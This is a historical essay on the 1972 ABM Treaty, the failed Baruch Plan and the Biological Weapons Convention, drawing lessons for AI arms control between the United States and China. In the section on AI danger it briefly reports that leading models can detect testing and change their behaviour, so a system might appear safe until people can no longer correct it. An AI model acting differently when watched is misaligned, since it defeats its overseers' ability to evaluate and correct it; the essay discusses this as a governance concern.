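The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could defend two areas with a radius of 150 kilometres, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The treaty also limited the radars in each area, allowing the capital, for example, up to six radar complexes, each no more than three kilometres across.

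Other articles closed off ways around these limits. Neither country could develop, test or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, or give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, which would make them less useful for guiding interceptors.

Each side would check the other's compliance with its own national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide anything from them. A Standing Consultative Commission would discuss doubts about compliance. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". A 1974 protocol reduced each side's two areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United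 States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1967 | President Lyndon Johnson presses the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, for missile talks at Glassboro, New Jersey, but gets no date |
| September 1967 | The Johnson administration announces a limited ABM system, Sentinel |
| August 1968 | A Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia prevents talks from starting |
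| March 1969 | Nixon replaces Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites |
| August 1969 | The Senate splits 50–50 on Safeguard, and the vice president's vote saves it |
| November 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki |
| April 1970 | Washington offers to limit ABMs to the two capitals, and Moscow accepts the idea |
| May 1971 | The two governments announce that they will negotiate an ABM agreement together with limits on offensive missiles |
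| May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign the treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles |
| December 2001 | President George W. Bush gives notice of withdrawal |
| June 2002 | The United States leaves the treaty |

### Two governments afraid of the same war

The shared-fear explanation is closely linked to the theory of the nuclear revolution, whose best-known proponents include Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser. The theory holds that once each side can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker, neither can win a nuclear war, and further competition is pointless. On this view, the two governments accepted that they were vulnerable to each other and signed the treaty to keep it that way.

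Some of their public statements support this. The treaty's preamble begins from the premise that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind". *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that each country's power to destroy the other had created "a sort of interdependence for survival". Robert McNamara, Johnson's Secretary of Defense, had told Kosygin at Glassboro why he thought missile defences were destabilising. *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (National Security Archive, 2021) quotes him speaking, in the month of the Glassboro meeting, of the "insane road" that both countries were following.

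Privately, however, Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest", because it would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He worried that a president facing a larger Soviet retaliation would be less resolute in a crisis, whereas a believer in mutual vulnerability would have counted the Soviet ability to retaliate in the ban's favour. Three weeks before the signing, Nixon told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT.

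Others in the same government did accept mutual vulnerability. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to ban ABMs altogether because he thought they would upset the balance between the two countries. Shared fear therefore explains why Smith wanted a treaty much better than it explains why Nixon signed one.

Fear of nuclear war also does not easily explain why the treaty was concluded in 1972. That fear peaked during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, and within a year it had helped produce the hotline and the partial test ban. But when the United States proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, the Soviet Union refused because it was behind. The ABM Treaty came eight years later, when the two countries were probably less afraid of each other than they had been during the crisis.

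### Kosygin's case for defence

Kosygin feared nuclear war and therefore thought countries should have missile defences. In February 1967, the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him in London to consider halting ABM development. He was astounded, according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). The Americans argued that offensive weapons were cheaper than defences, and he asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences.

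Fear of war did not by itself determine whether a government favoured building missile defences or banning them. Kosygin and McNamara both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether such defences would make one more likely.

Kosygin was closer to McNamara's view than these remarks suggest. In the same conversation, he said he fully understood that defences led the other side to build more offensive weapons, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they were very costly. He objected mainly to restricting defences while leaving offensive weapons unrestricted. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the talks that probably dates from 1968, reports that at Glassboro in June he told McNamara he would agree with him if they considered offensive and defensive weapons together. McNamara and Johnson replied that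 this was what they had in mind, but Kosygin still would not name a date.

Kosygin had good reasons to delay. American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1968, when the United States would have 1,054. A freeze at that point would have preserved an American lead of nearly two to one. Kieninger adds that the Politburo had not authorised him to bargain. Some of what Kosygin said in 1967 may therefore have been a way to postpone talks until the Soviet Union caught up, so it is risky to treat it all as sincere.

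Whatever Kosygin believed, Soviet policy changed over the next three years. When SALT opened in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, described ABMs as destabilising. Kissinger nevertheless thought Moscow would probably want a limited system against countries such as China, and Nixon wrote in the margin of his report, "This is what they will insist on." Instead, in April 1970, the Soviet delegation responded favourably to the smallest defence on offer. It reaffirmed this choice in August and later proposed that the treaty explicitly ban nationwide defences.

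### Did scientists change minds in Moscow?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American experts had developed the theory of nuclear arms control and spread it to their Soviet counterparts. Matthew Evangelista, in his book *Unarmed Forces*, traced how the idea spread within the Soviet Union. Much of the contact between American and Soviet experts took place at the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists that began in 1957, when Americans and Soviets had few other places to discuss nuclear policy.

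In a later letter to the Federation of American Scientists (described in Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*), a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences recalled that American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile, because simple countermeasures could defeat them, and counterproductive, because they would start a race between defence and offence.

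In a September 1972 report for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with the ABM Treaty, according to a presentation from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. But Millionshchikov was a leading participant in the Pugwash conferences and had an interest in making them look useful. He also credited them with five other agreements, including the partial test ban and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

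In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examined Evangelista's case and concluded that Pugwash was probably needed for the Soviet side to propose such strict limits and to be enthusiastic about them, but not for the treaty itself. The scientists gave Soviet leaders another reason to do something that already appealed to them. Rani thinks the chances are about even that the leaders would have agreed without the scientists convincing them that ABMs were destabilising.

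According to a document in the National Security Archive, a Soviet contact told an American official after the Glassboro summit that the Soviet government had argued at length over missile defence. The contact said that opponents of an agreement, apparently the military, raised technical objections that a diplomat could not dispute. Soviet physicists could dispute them, which may be why their advice mattered. Fuller records of the Politburo's discussions would help historians judge how much it mattered.

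### Defences that did not work

Soviet leaders had been building a missile defence around Moscow since the mid-1960s, but by August 1970 they had cut it back considerably. The CIA thought they had probably recognised that a determined attacker could defeat it, either by sending too many warheads at once or by continuing to attack until the interceptors ran out.

The United States had begun testing missiles that could each carry several warheads and send them to separate targets, which made defense harder. If each missile carries eight warheads, 13 missiles are enough to use up 100 interceptors, even if the interceptors never miss. The defender would need at least eight more interceptors for each missile the attacker adds.

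American officials were just as doubtful about their own system. In January 1971, two members of Kissinger's staff, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Wayne Smith, reported that, on a pessimistic estimate of the Soviet threat in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles than no defence would.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty partly because ABM technology might improve. If they had simply considered the weapons worthless, each could have stopped building them without a treaty. In 1971, American officials argued over whether to ban future ABM systems based on lasers, which one diplomat compared to the science-fiction hero "Buck Rogers". Nixon eventually told his negotiators to seek a ban on deploying such systems while allowing research on land-based lasers.

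The poor performance of missile defences and persuasion by scientists are hard to separate as explanations for the treaty, because half of what American physicists taught their Soviet colleagues was that defences would fail. The Soviet military could have learned the same thing from the problems with its own system around Moscow.

### A Senate divided 50–50

Johnson had wanted to avoid a race in missile defences because he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if only the United States held back, so he looked for an agreement that would restrain both countries. But Nixon had promised voters that he would restore American superiority. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, describes how Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, planned to use American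 strengths in computers, electronics and precision manufacturing to build a better ABM system than the Soviet Union could.

One explanation for the treaty is that Congress would not pay for the full Safeguard ABM system. Opponents of Safeguard worried about the arms race, the influence of the arms industry and whether the system would work. After the Senate's tied vote of August 1969, Defense Secretary Laird and his deputy, Packard, concluded that they would not get their 12 sites soon. They then began arguing for strict limits on ABMs, which would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites that Congress had approved for the United States.

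The payoff letters from the earlier models help explain why Laird and Packard reversed their position. They ranked an American defence without a Soviet one (T) above mutual restraint (C), so in a prisoner's dilemma they would have built. Once Congress took that choice away, the United States would be left with the worst outcome (S) if the Soviet Union built a large system. A treaty offered C instead, so Laird and Packard had strong reason to ask for joint restraint even though they still wanted to race.

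In April 1970, the American delegation offered to limit each side to a defence of its capital, officially abbreviated as NCA. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have strengthened their case to Congress for more Safeguard sites. When the Soviet delegation showed interest, Laird worried that the news would leak and further damage Safeguard. Congress did not want to pay for a site in Washington, so the United States had offered to limit itself to a defence it was unlikely to build. The following year, Kissinger said, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA."

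The Nixon administration spent much of 1971 trying to undo its own offer. In March, it proposed four American sites for one Soviet site, which the Soviet delegates found absurd. It then proposed ratios of three to one and two to one. Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the sites he was demanding. He wanted them because the administration had already asked Congress to fund them and because the demand might put pressure on Moscow.

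Congress's reluctance explains why Washington accepted low limits but not why Moscow did. If Soviet leaders had been certain that Congress would keep refusing, they could have built a large defence of their own while Congress restrained the United States. They may have feared that Congress would change its mind. Nixon encouraged this fear, and hoped the four-to-one proposal would make them suspect that Safeguard would grow into a nationwide defence.

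### Arms control as a way to compete

Some historians think that both governments used the treaty to improve their position in the arms race. The United States had stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1968, at 1,054, while the Soviet Union was still building them quickly. Nixon and Kissinger saw Safeguard, the American anti-missile system, as a bargaining chip. Congress was underfunding it, and they could trade limits on it for limits on the growing Soviet missile programme.

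The agreements of 1972 look much like that trade. Moscow had wanted to settle ABMs separately, but Kissinger insisted on negotiating a freeze on offensive missiles at the same time. The Interim Agreement then held the Soviet Union to 1,607 launchers for intercontinental missiles. This was far more than the American total, but the Soviet number would probably have kept rising without an agreement.

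Maurer finds that Laird's side also won less visible concessions in the ABM Treaty, which allowed the United States to keep a working site, test interceptors and research new technologies. A total ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their test programme. They and Kissinger's staff also insisted on the right to withdraw, which the Soviet negotiators considered unnecessary. Smith's supporters could regard the treaty as permanent, while Laird's saw it as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress provided more money. Maurer extends the argument to all the SALT negotiations in a later book, *Competitive Arms Control*.

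Brendan Rittenhouse Green goes further in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), arguing that American leaders never believed the nuclear balance was secure and used arms control to shift the arms race from the number of weapons, where Congress limited them, to quality, where they expected to win. Reviewers in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) praised his archival research, but not all of them accepted his conclusion. Glaser thinks Green exaggerates how fragile the balance was, and Cunningham notes that his evidence is mostly about the United States. In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, Perkovich (2021) objects that Green attacks a "straw-man version" of the rival theory.

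James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all hid their true beliefs about nuclear weapons behind strategic language, according to LSE's summary of the book. If Cameron is right, Kissinger's talk of interdependence in June 1972 is weak evidence for the shared-fear explanation, since Kissinger was then trying to win senators over to the agreements.

The evidence that competition explains Soviet behaviour is weaker. Kissinger reported that the Soviet delegates were concerned about Safeguard, and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear American electronics. But this evidence comes from American files, and Maurer himself says that what is known about Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

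### What satellites could count

Whatever their reasons, both governments chose limits they could check from a distance. An ABM site needed large radars and fixed launchers, and defending a whole country would have required many sites. American intelligence was already reporting on the construction around Moscow in 1966. In 1971, the Soviet negotiators would not formally name their test range at Sary Shagan, but were willing to state that both sides knew where the existing ranges were.

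Neither government had to admit inspectors, so the treaty avoided the conflict between transparency and security that had troubled the talks on a comprehensive test ban. Breakout would also have been slow. A country would probably have seen its rival's new radars years before they could support a nationwide defence, giving it much longer to respond than countries have in the models of an AI pause.

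The negotiators still had to work hard to prevent less visible forms of cheating. An improved anti-aircraft missile might also stop a strategic missile, and a satellite photograph would not show the difference. They therefore limited how each side could test its anti-aircraft systems and how powerful certain radars could be.

But these sites had been just as easy to see in 1967, when Kosygin would not discuss them, so although good verification made a treaty possible, it does not explain why the Soviet Union came to want one.

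### Détente, Vietnam and China

By the early 1970s, both governments also wanted détente, a policy of improving relations. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, argues in the chapter *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a nuclear agreement as part of détente and did not care much about the agreement's details. That would explain why they accepted terms that Laird disliked.

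The Vietnam War both hindered and encouraged an agreement. At Glassboro, Kosygin said that talk of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the war continued, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But the war also made Americans less willing to pay for new weapons. In February 1969, Nixon told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that arms talks would depend on progress in political disputes, by which he chiefly meant Soviet help in ending the war. Moscow had little influence over North Vietnam's negotiators, and the arms talks began without that help.

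When North Vietnam and its allies launched a major offensive in the spring of 1972, Nixon considered giving up the summit and the treaty. Kissinger reported from Moscow that the Soviet leaders seemed embarrassed by the offensive and wanted the summit for reasons that went far beyond Vietnam. The summit went ahead in May while the war was still escalating. The war did not prevent an agreement that year, though it had helped to delay one in 1967.

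Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 may have given Soviet leaders another reason to want a successful summit, since they had quarrelled with China and would not have wanted Washington to side with it. But they had accepted the idea of very small ABM systems in April 1970, more than a year before Nixon announced the visit. The opening to China could have affected when and how eagerly they signed, but not the basic bargain.

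### The weapon they left alone

Neither the ABM Treaty nor the Interim Agreement limited how many warheads a missile could carry, even though multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) probably did more than ABMs to make a surprise attack advantageous. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, an attacker needs two single-warhead missiles to destroy one, but a single missile with eight warheads can destroy four.

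American officials knew this at the time. In 1969, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Smith directed, predicted that 400 large Soviet missiles could carry 3,200 warheads by 1978, about three for every American intercontinental missile. Smith proposed that both countries stop where they were and ban MIRVs along with ABMs. He warned that limiting some weapons and leaving others free would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

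The chance to ban MIRVs was brief, because a ban had to come before either side had tested enough to build a reliable weapon. Satellites or radars could detect the tests, but once a missile was in its silo, nobody could count its warheads without opening it. The United States had begun testing in August 1968. By June 1969, it had completed seven tests with Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the following year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed even a temporary halt, arguing that it "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary".

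Nixon forbade Smith to present his proposal. But many in Congress wanted a ban, so in April 1970 the administration offered one, which Kieninger believes it designed so that Moscow would reject it. The proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment but not testing, without inspectors. Under the American plan, the United States could have kept producing a weapon it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not have tested its own. The Soviet plan would have let Moscow catch up in testing, and satellites could not have verified its ban on production.

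The Interim Agreement therefore left the United States well ahead in warheads. In June 1972, Nixon's aide Alexander Haig told Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. This lead did not last, because the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles.

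If both governments had wanted above all to make a first strike unattractive, they should have tried much harder to ban MIRVs. A defender of the shared-fear explanation could reply that limits on defences removed much of the need for MIRVs, which the United States had developed partly to overwhelm Soviet defences. Nixon's advisers expected an ABM ban to lead almost automatically to a MIRV ban. But the administration kept building MIRVs after Moscow had accepted a minimal defence. In July 1970, Packard saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union keep its Moscow site, because that would make MIRVs easier to justify to Congress.

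### How much fear accounts for

The explanations do not all cope equally well with the three awkward facts about the treaty.

| Explanation | Nearly ten years between the missile crisis and the treaty | Kosygin's defence of ABMs in 1967 | No limit on MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Hard to explain, since fear had been greater in 1962 | Hard to explain, since he also feared war | Hard to explain |
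| Scientists' persuasion | Fits, if persuasion took years | Fits | Fits poorly, since many American experts wanted both bans |
| Costly, ineffective defences | Fits, since doubts grew with experience | Fits partly, since he already complained of the cost | Fits, since MIRVs were cheap and effective |
| American politics | Fits, since Congress nearly stopped Safeguard in 1969 | No bearing | Fits poorly, since many in Congress wanted a ban |
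| Competitive advantage | Fits, since Moscow first wanted to catch up | Fits, if he was playing for time | Fits best, since Washington expected to stay ahead |
| Easy observation | Fits poorly, since ABM sites were visible by 1966 | No bearing | Fits partly, since only tests were easy to see |
| Détente | Fits partly | Fits, since he cited Vietnam | No bearing |

Most of these explanations are compatible because they account for different parts of the outcome. The role of Congress explains why the United States made its offer, while cost and scientific advice help explain why Moscow liked it. Détente mainly helps explain the timing, and ease of observation mainly helps explain the form of the limits. Even the claims that defences did not work and that Moscow feared American defences are compatible, if the first is about the systems of 1970 and the second is about those the United States might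 have by 1985.

Shared fear and competitive advantage conflict as explanations if both describe the same person. Kissinger could hardly have thought a nuclear advantage useless while working to preserve one. But both explanations can apply to a government, because its officials may support a treaty for different reasons. The ABM Treaty needed the support of both Smith, who accepted mutual vulnerability, and Laird, who wanted to escape it.

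Fear of nuclear war was probably necessary for the treaty. Without it, nobody would have minded whether a defence encouraged a first strike, and some of the senators who opposed Safeguard would have had less reason to do so. But fear had existed for years without producing a treaty, and Kosygin used it to argue for the opposite policy. It also does not explain why the two governments limited defences but not MIRVs. The treaty also depended on rough equality in missiles, a weak American programme and sites that satellites could watch, none of which resulted from fear.

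If Congress had paid for all 12 Safeguard sites, Laird and Packard would have had no reason to ask for strict limits, and Nixon would probably have kept building. The two countries might still have reached an agreement, but it would have allowed much larger defences, even though mutual fear would have been the same.

The end of the treaty supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s, President Bill Clinton tried to amend it to allow a small defence against countries such as North Korea, but the negotiations failed, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Bush then used the withdrawal clause that Laird's side had insisted on. He gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, as the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, still considered the treaty a source of stability. The two countries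 could still destroy each other, but by then neither expected the other to try.

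## Where fear failed, and how fear of AI differs from fear of nuclear war

The hotline, the partial test ban and the ABM Treaty are the usual evidence that frightened rivals can reach agreement, but looking only at agreements that worked makes fear seem more powerful than it is. In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed placing atomic energy under international control and failed to agree. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

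### Atomic energy under one roof

On 14 June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". If it failed, he said, "then we have damned every man to be the slave of fear" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

Baruch's plan grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had finished in March. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the committee's consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspecting national programmes would never be enough. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be left far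 ahead of the others if the system collapsed.

The committee deliberately said nothing about enforcement to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to a history from OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Baruch insisted on penalties that no country could veto. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
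|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of resources, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up in the final stage | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Control | An international authority runs dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | Two UN committees exchange information and oversee compliance |
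| Punishment | Swift penalties, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Does not apply | Applies |

The worst disagreement was about who should go first. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium and thorium. Under Baruch's plan, it would have disclosed this information before the United States gave up anything. Washington could then have abandoned the agreement and used the list of Soviet mines and factories as a list of targets. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

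To illustrate how much confidence either order required, suppose that completing the plan is worth 1 to each country, and that a country that goes first loses 3 if its rival then stops. It should go first only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the rival will follow. If a smaller first step put only 0.3 at risk, the country would need to be only 23 per cent sure, provided that a rival who matched that step could be relied on for the rest. But the steps were hard to divide, because a survey of mines and factories reveals most of its useful information at once, and a country's last few bombs matter most when its rival has none.

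Baruch cared more about the veto. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it without a vote. But Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, records that the talks dragged on until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

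### Whether Stalin would have accepted anything

Many historians doubt that any proposal could have succeeded. Stalin was committed to building a Soviet bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. Soviet records in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

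Other writers put more of the blame on the American terms. Wu faults American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch's plan was a propaganda ploy from the start. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors at RAND draw the lesson for AI that a country cannot be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in its rival's lead.

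These explanations differ on whether better diplomacy could have helped. If Stalin would have refused any offer, fairer terms would have made no difference. Zaidi and Dafoe lean towards this view and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough. They think only very different circumstances could have led to an agreement. For example, two countries with equal armies and atomic programmes could more easily have designed a bargain in which both gave up the same things. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

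The plan's failure is weaker evidence against mutual fear than Baruch's speech makes it seem, because the decision-makers were less afraid than the speech implied. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not appear to fear either the bomb's destructive power or an arms race. Most American policymakers expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Matthew Rendall judges that President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it (*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of his 2026 study of the bomb's history).

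Greater fear would not have solved the problem of inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any form of monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union to threaten its existence. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, no arrangement could have met both the transparency and security requirements.

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied the failure of atomic control in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014 in a dissertation whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He argued that great powers can take extraordinary measures together when their leaders see a danger as a threat to humanity, but fail to when leaders see it mainly as a matter of national security, so that "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

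According to Sears, which view wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence and what leaders believe. If he is right, two governments will cooperate only if they fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other. A shifting balance of power can make them fear each other more, even if their fear of losing control stays the same.

### A ban that nobody could check

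President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and did not want poorer countries to copy them. The United States therefore gave up little when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes, but it provides for no inspections. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The exception for protective work also made cheating easy to hide, because a laboratory needs dangerous germs to test a vaccine against them, and the same vats can produce either a vaccine or a weapon.

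Moscow signed because the treaty brought it credit for disarmament and bound other countries, and there was little chance of being caught violating it. Soviet military leaders wanted to keep their weapons. In the early 1970s, scientists led by the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov also persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible. A secret programme would also bring money to a science that Stalin's regime had badly damaged. In 1973 and 1974, just after signing, the government created Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian biotechnology organisation. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

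Soviet officials also thought the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and moved to the United States in 1992, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the United States had merely hidden its programme better. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

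It is unclear how much this belief mattered. If Moscow would have stopped once it knew that the Americans had, the two countries were in an assurance game, and Soviet visits to American laboratories might have prevented the whole programme. If Moscow wanted the weapons regardless of what the Americans did, only a serious risk of exposure would have deterred it. The second explanation seems more likely, because the Soviet programme began in the late 1920s, well before the American one, and the army and the scientists had their own reasons to expand it. But the false belief made cheating easy to justify. Alibek writes that he found no weapons programme when he visited American sites in December 1991.

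The rest of the world took much longer to learn about the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had existed.

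Pasechnik defected roughly 15 years after Biopreparat was founded, whereas a country in Gan's model of an AI pause has at most 12 months to discover a breakout. Insiders eventually exposed Biopreparat, which supports the case for whistleblower protection in an AI agreement, but the delay also shows how long a large workforce can keep a secret.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a government can sign a ban on a weapon, believe its rival is breaking the ban, and build the weapon itself for years before being found out. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union feared germ warfare in 1972 as much as nuclear war, so the convention doesn't show what strong fear can achieve without verification.

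### A danger still in dispute

Everyone could see what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. The accident risks of AI are harder to recognise, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that they can seem "theory dependent, or fantastic". Rendall and colleagues likewise expect policymakers who lack direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. So even if both governments are afraid, they may disagree about how dangerous a particular system is, and therefore about what to stop.

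The contrast with the bomb is smaller than it looks, however. According to Rendall, people in 1945 did not agree that nuclear weapons threatened humanity's existence or called for extraordinary measures. By the time that view had spread, governments had built armies and alliances around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. The political scientist Florian Rabitz finds the same difficulty with new technologies in general. Uncertainty prevents strong agreements at first, and by the time it fades, societies depend on the technology.

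AI may reach the second stage sooner. In the 1940s, nobody knew whether atomic energy would have much commercial value, whereas AI is already a major industry. A serious accident might settle the dispute about the danger, as Hiroshima partly did for the bomb. But Rendall and colleagues point out that today's leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so a system might look safe until people had lost the ability to correct it.

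### Counting, ownership and speed

AI agreements would be harder to monitor than nuclear ones because satellites could count missiles and ABM sites, while much of the progress in AI leaves nothing to photograph. But nuclear weapons were not always easy to monitor either. In 1946, American officials believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and its first test surprised most of them. Agreements to limit the number of weapons came only after both sides had better instruments and weapons that stayed in fixed places. AI could also become easier to monitor if inspectors and trusted hardware improve quickly enough. For now, telling a permitted training run from a forbidden one is hard in much the same way as telling a vaccine laboratory from a biological weapons laboratory.

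Private ownership also makes AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons. Truman's government owned every American bomb and could have handed them over itself. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A frightened government has to restrain its companies before it can promise a rival anything. Those companies can lobby against restraints, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that some of them exaggerate the Chinese threat for their own benefit.

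A third country could also ruin an agreement between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects to develop artificial general intelligence, spread across 37 countries. Very few could have competed with the leading laboratories, but better algorithms may eventually let smaller groups do what only the largest can do now.

One advantage of private ownership is that AI research is more public and international than the atomic programmes of the 1940s were. Zaidi and Dafoe add that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and that their interests conflict less completely. They wrote this in 2021, before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the claim about interests has probably become less true since.

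The speed of AI development mostly makes cooperation harder. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, doubling about every 16 months. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently doubled about every nine months. More important, a change in method can make a limit on AI obsolete without any new hardware. In this respect AI is more like missiles with multiple warheads, which negotiators had only a couple of years to ban, than like missile-defence radars, which were slow to build.

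But a fast-moving technology also makes it harder to feel safely ahead. American leaders were less interested in giving up the bomb because they were confident of a long atomic monopoly. A government whose lead in AI is a few months has less reason to be that confident, and so more reason to bargain.

### What threats cannot reach

Once each nuclear rival could retaliate even after a surprise attack, more weapons gained it little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a state. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States and China invest so heavily in AI because it can greatly amplify a state's power. Limits on AI are harder to agree on because each side can always hope to gain from going further.

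A government cannot prevent its rival from losing control of an AI system by threatening it, either. China might refrain from launching missiles because the United States would retaliate, but an American threat would not help a Chinese laboratory control a system it did not understand. Threats could at most discourage Beijing from building the system, which is what MAIM proposes.

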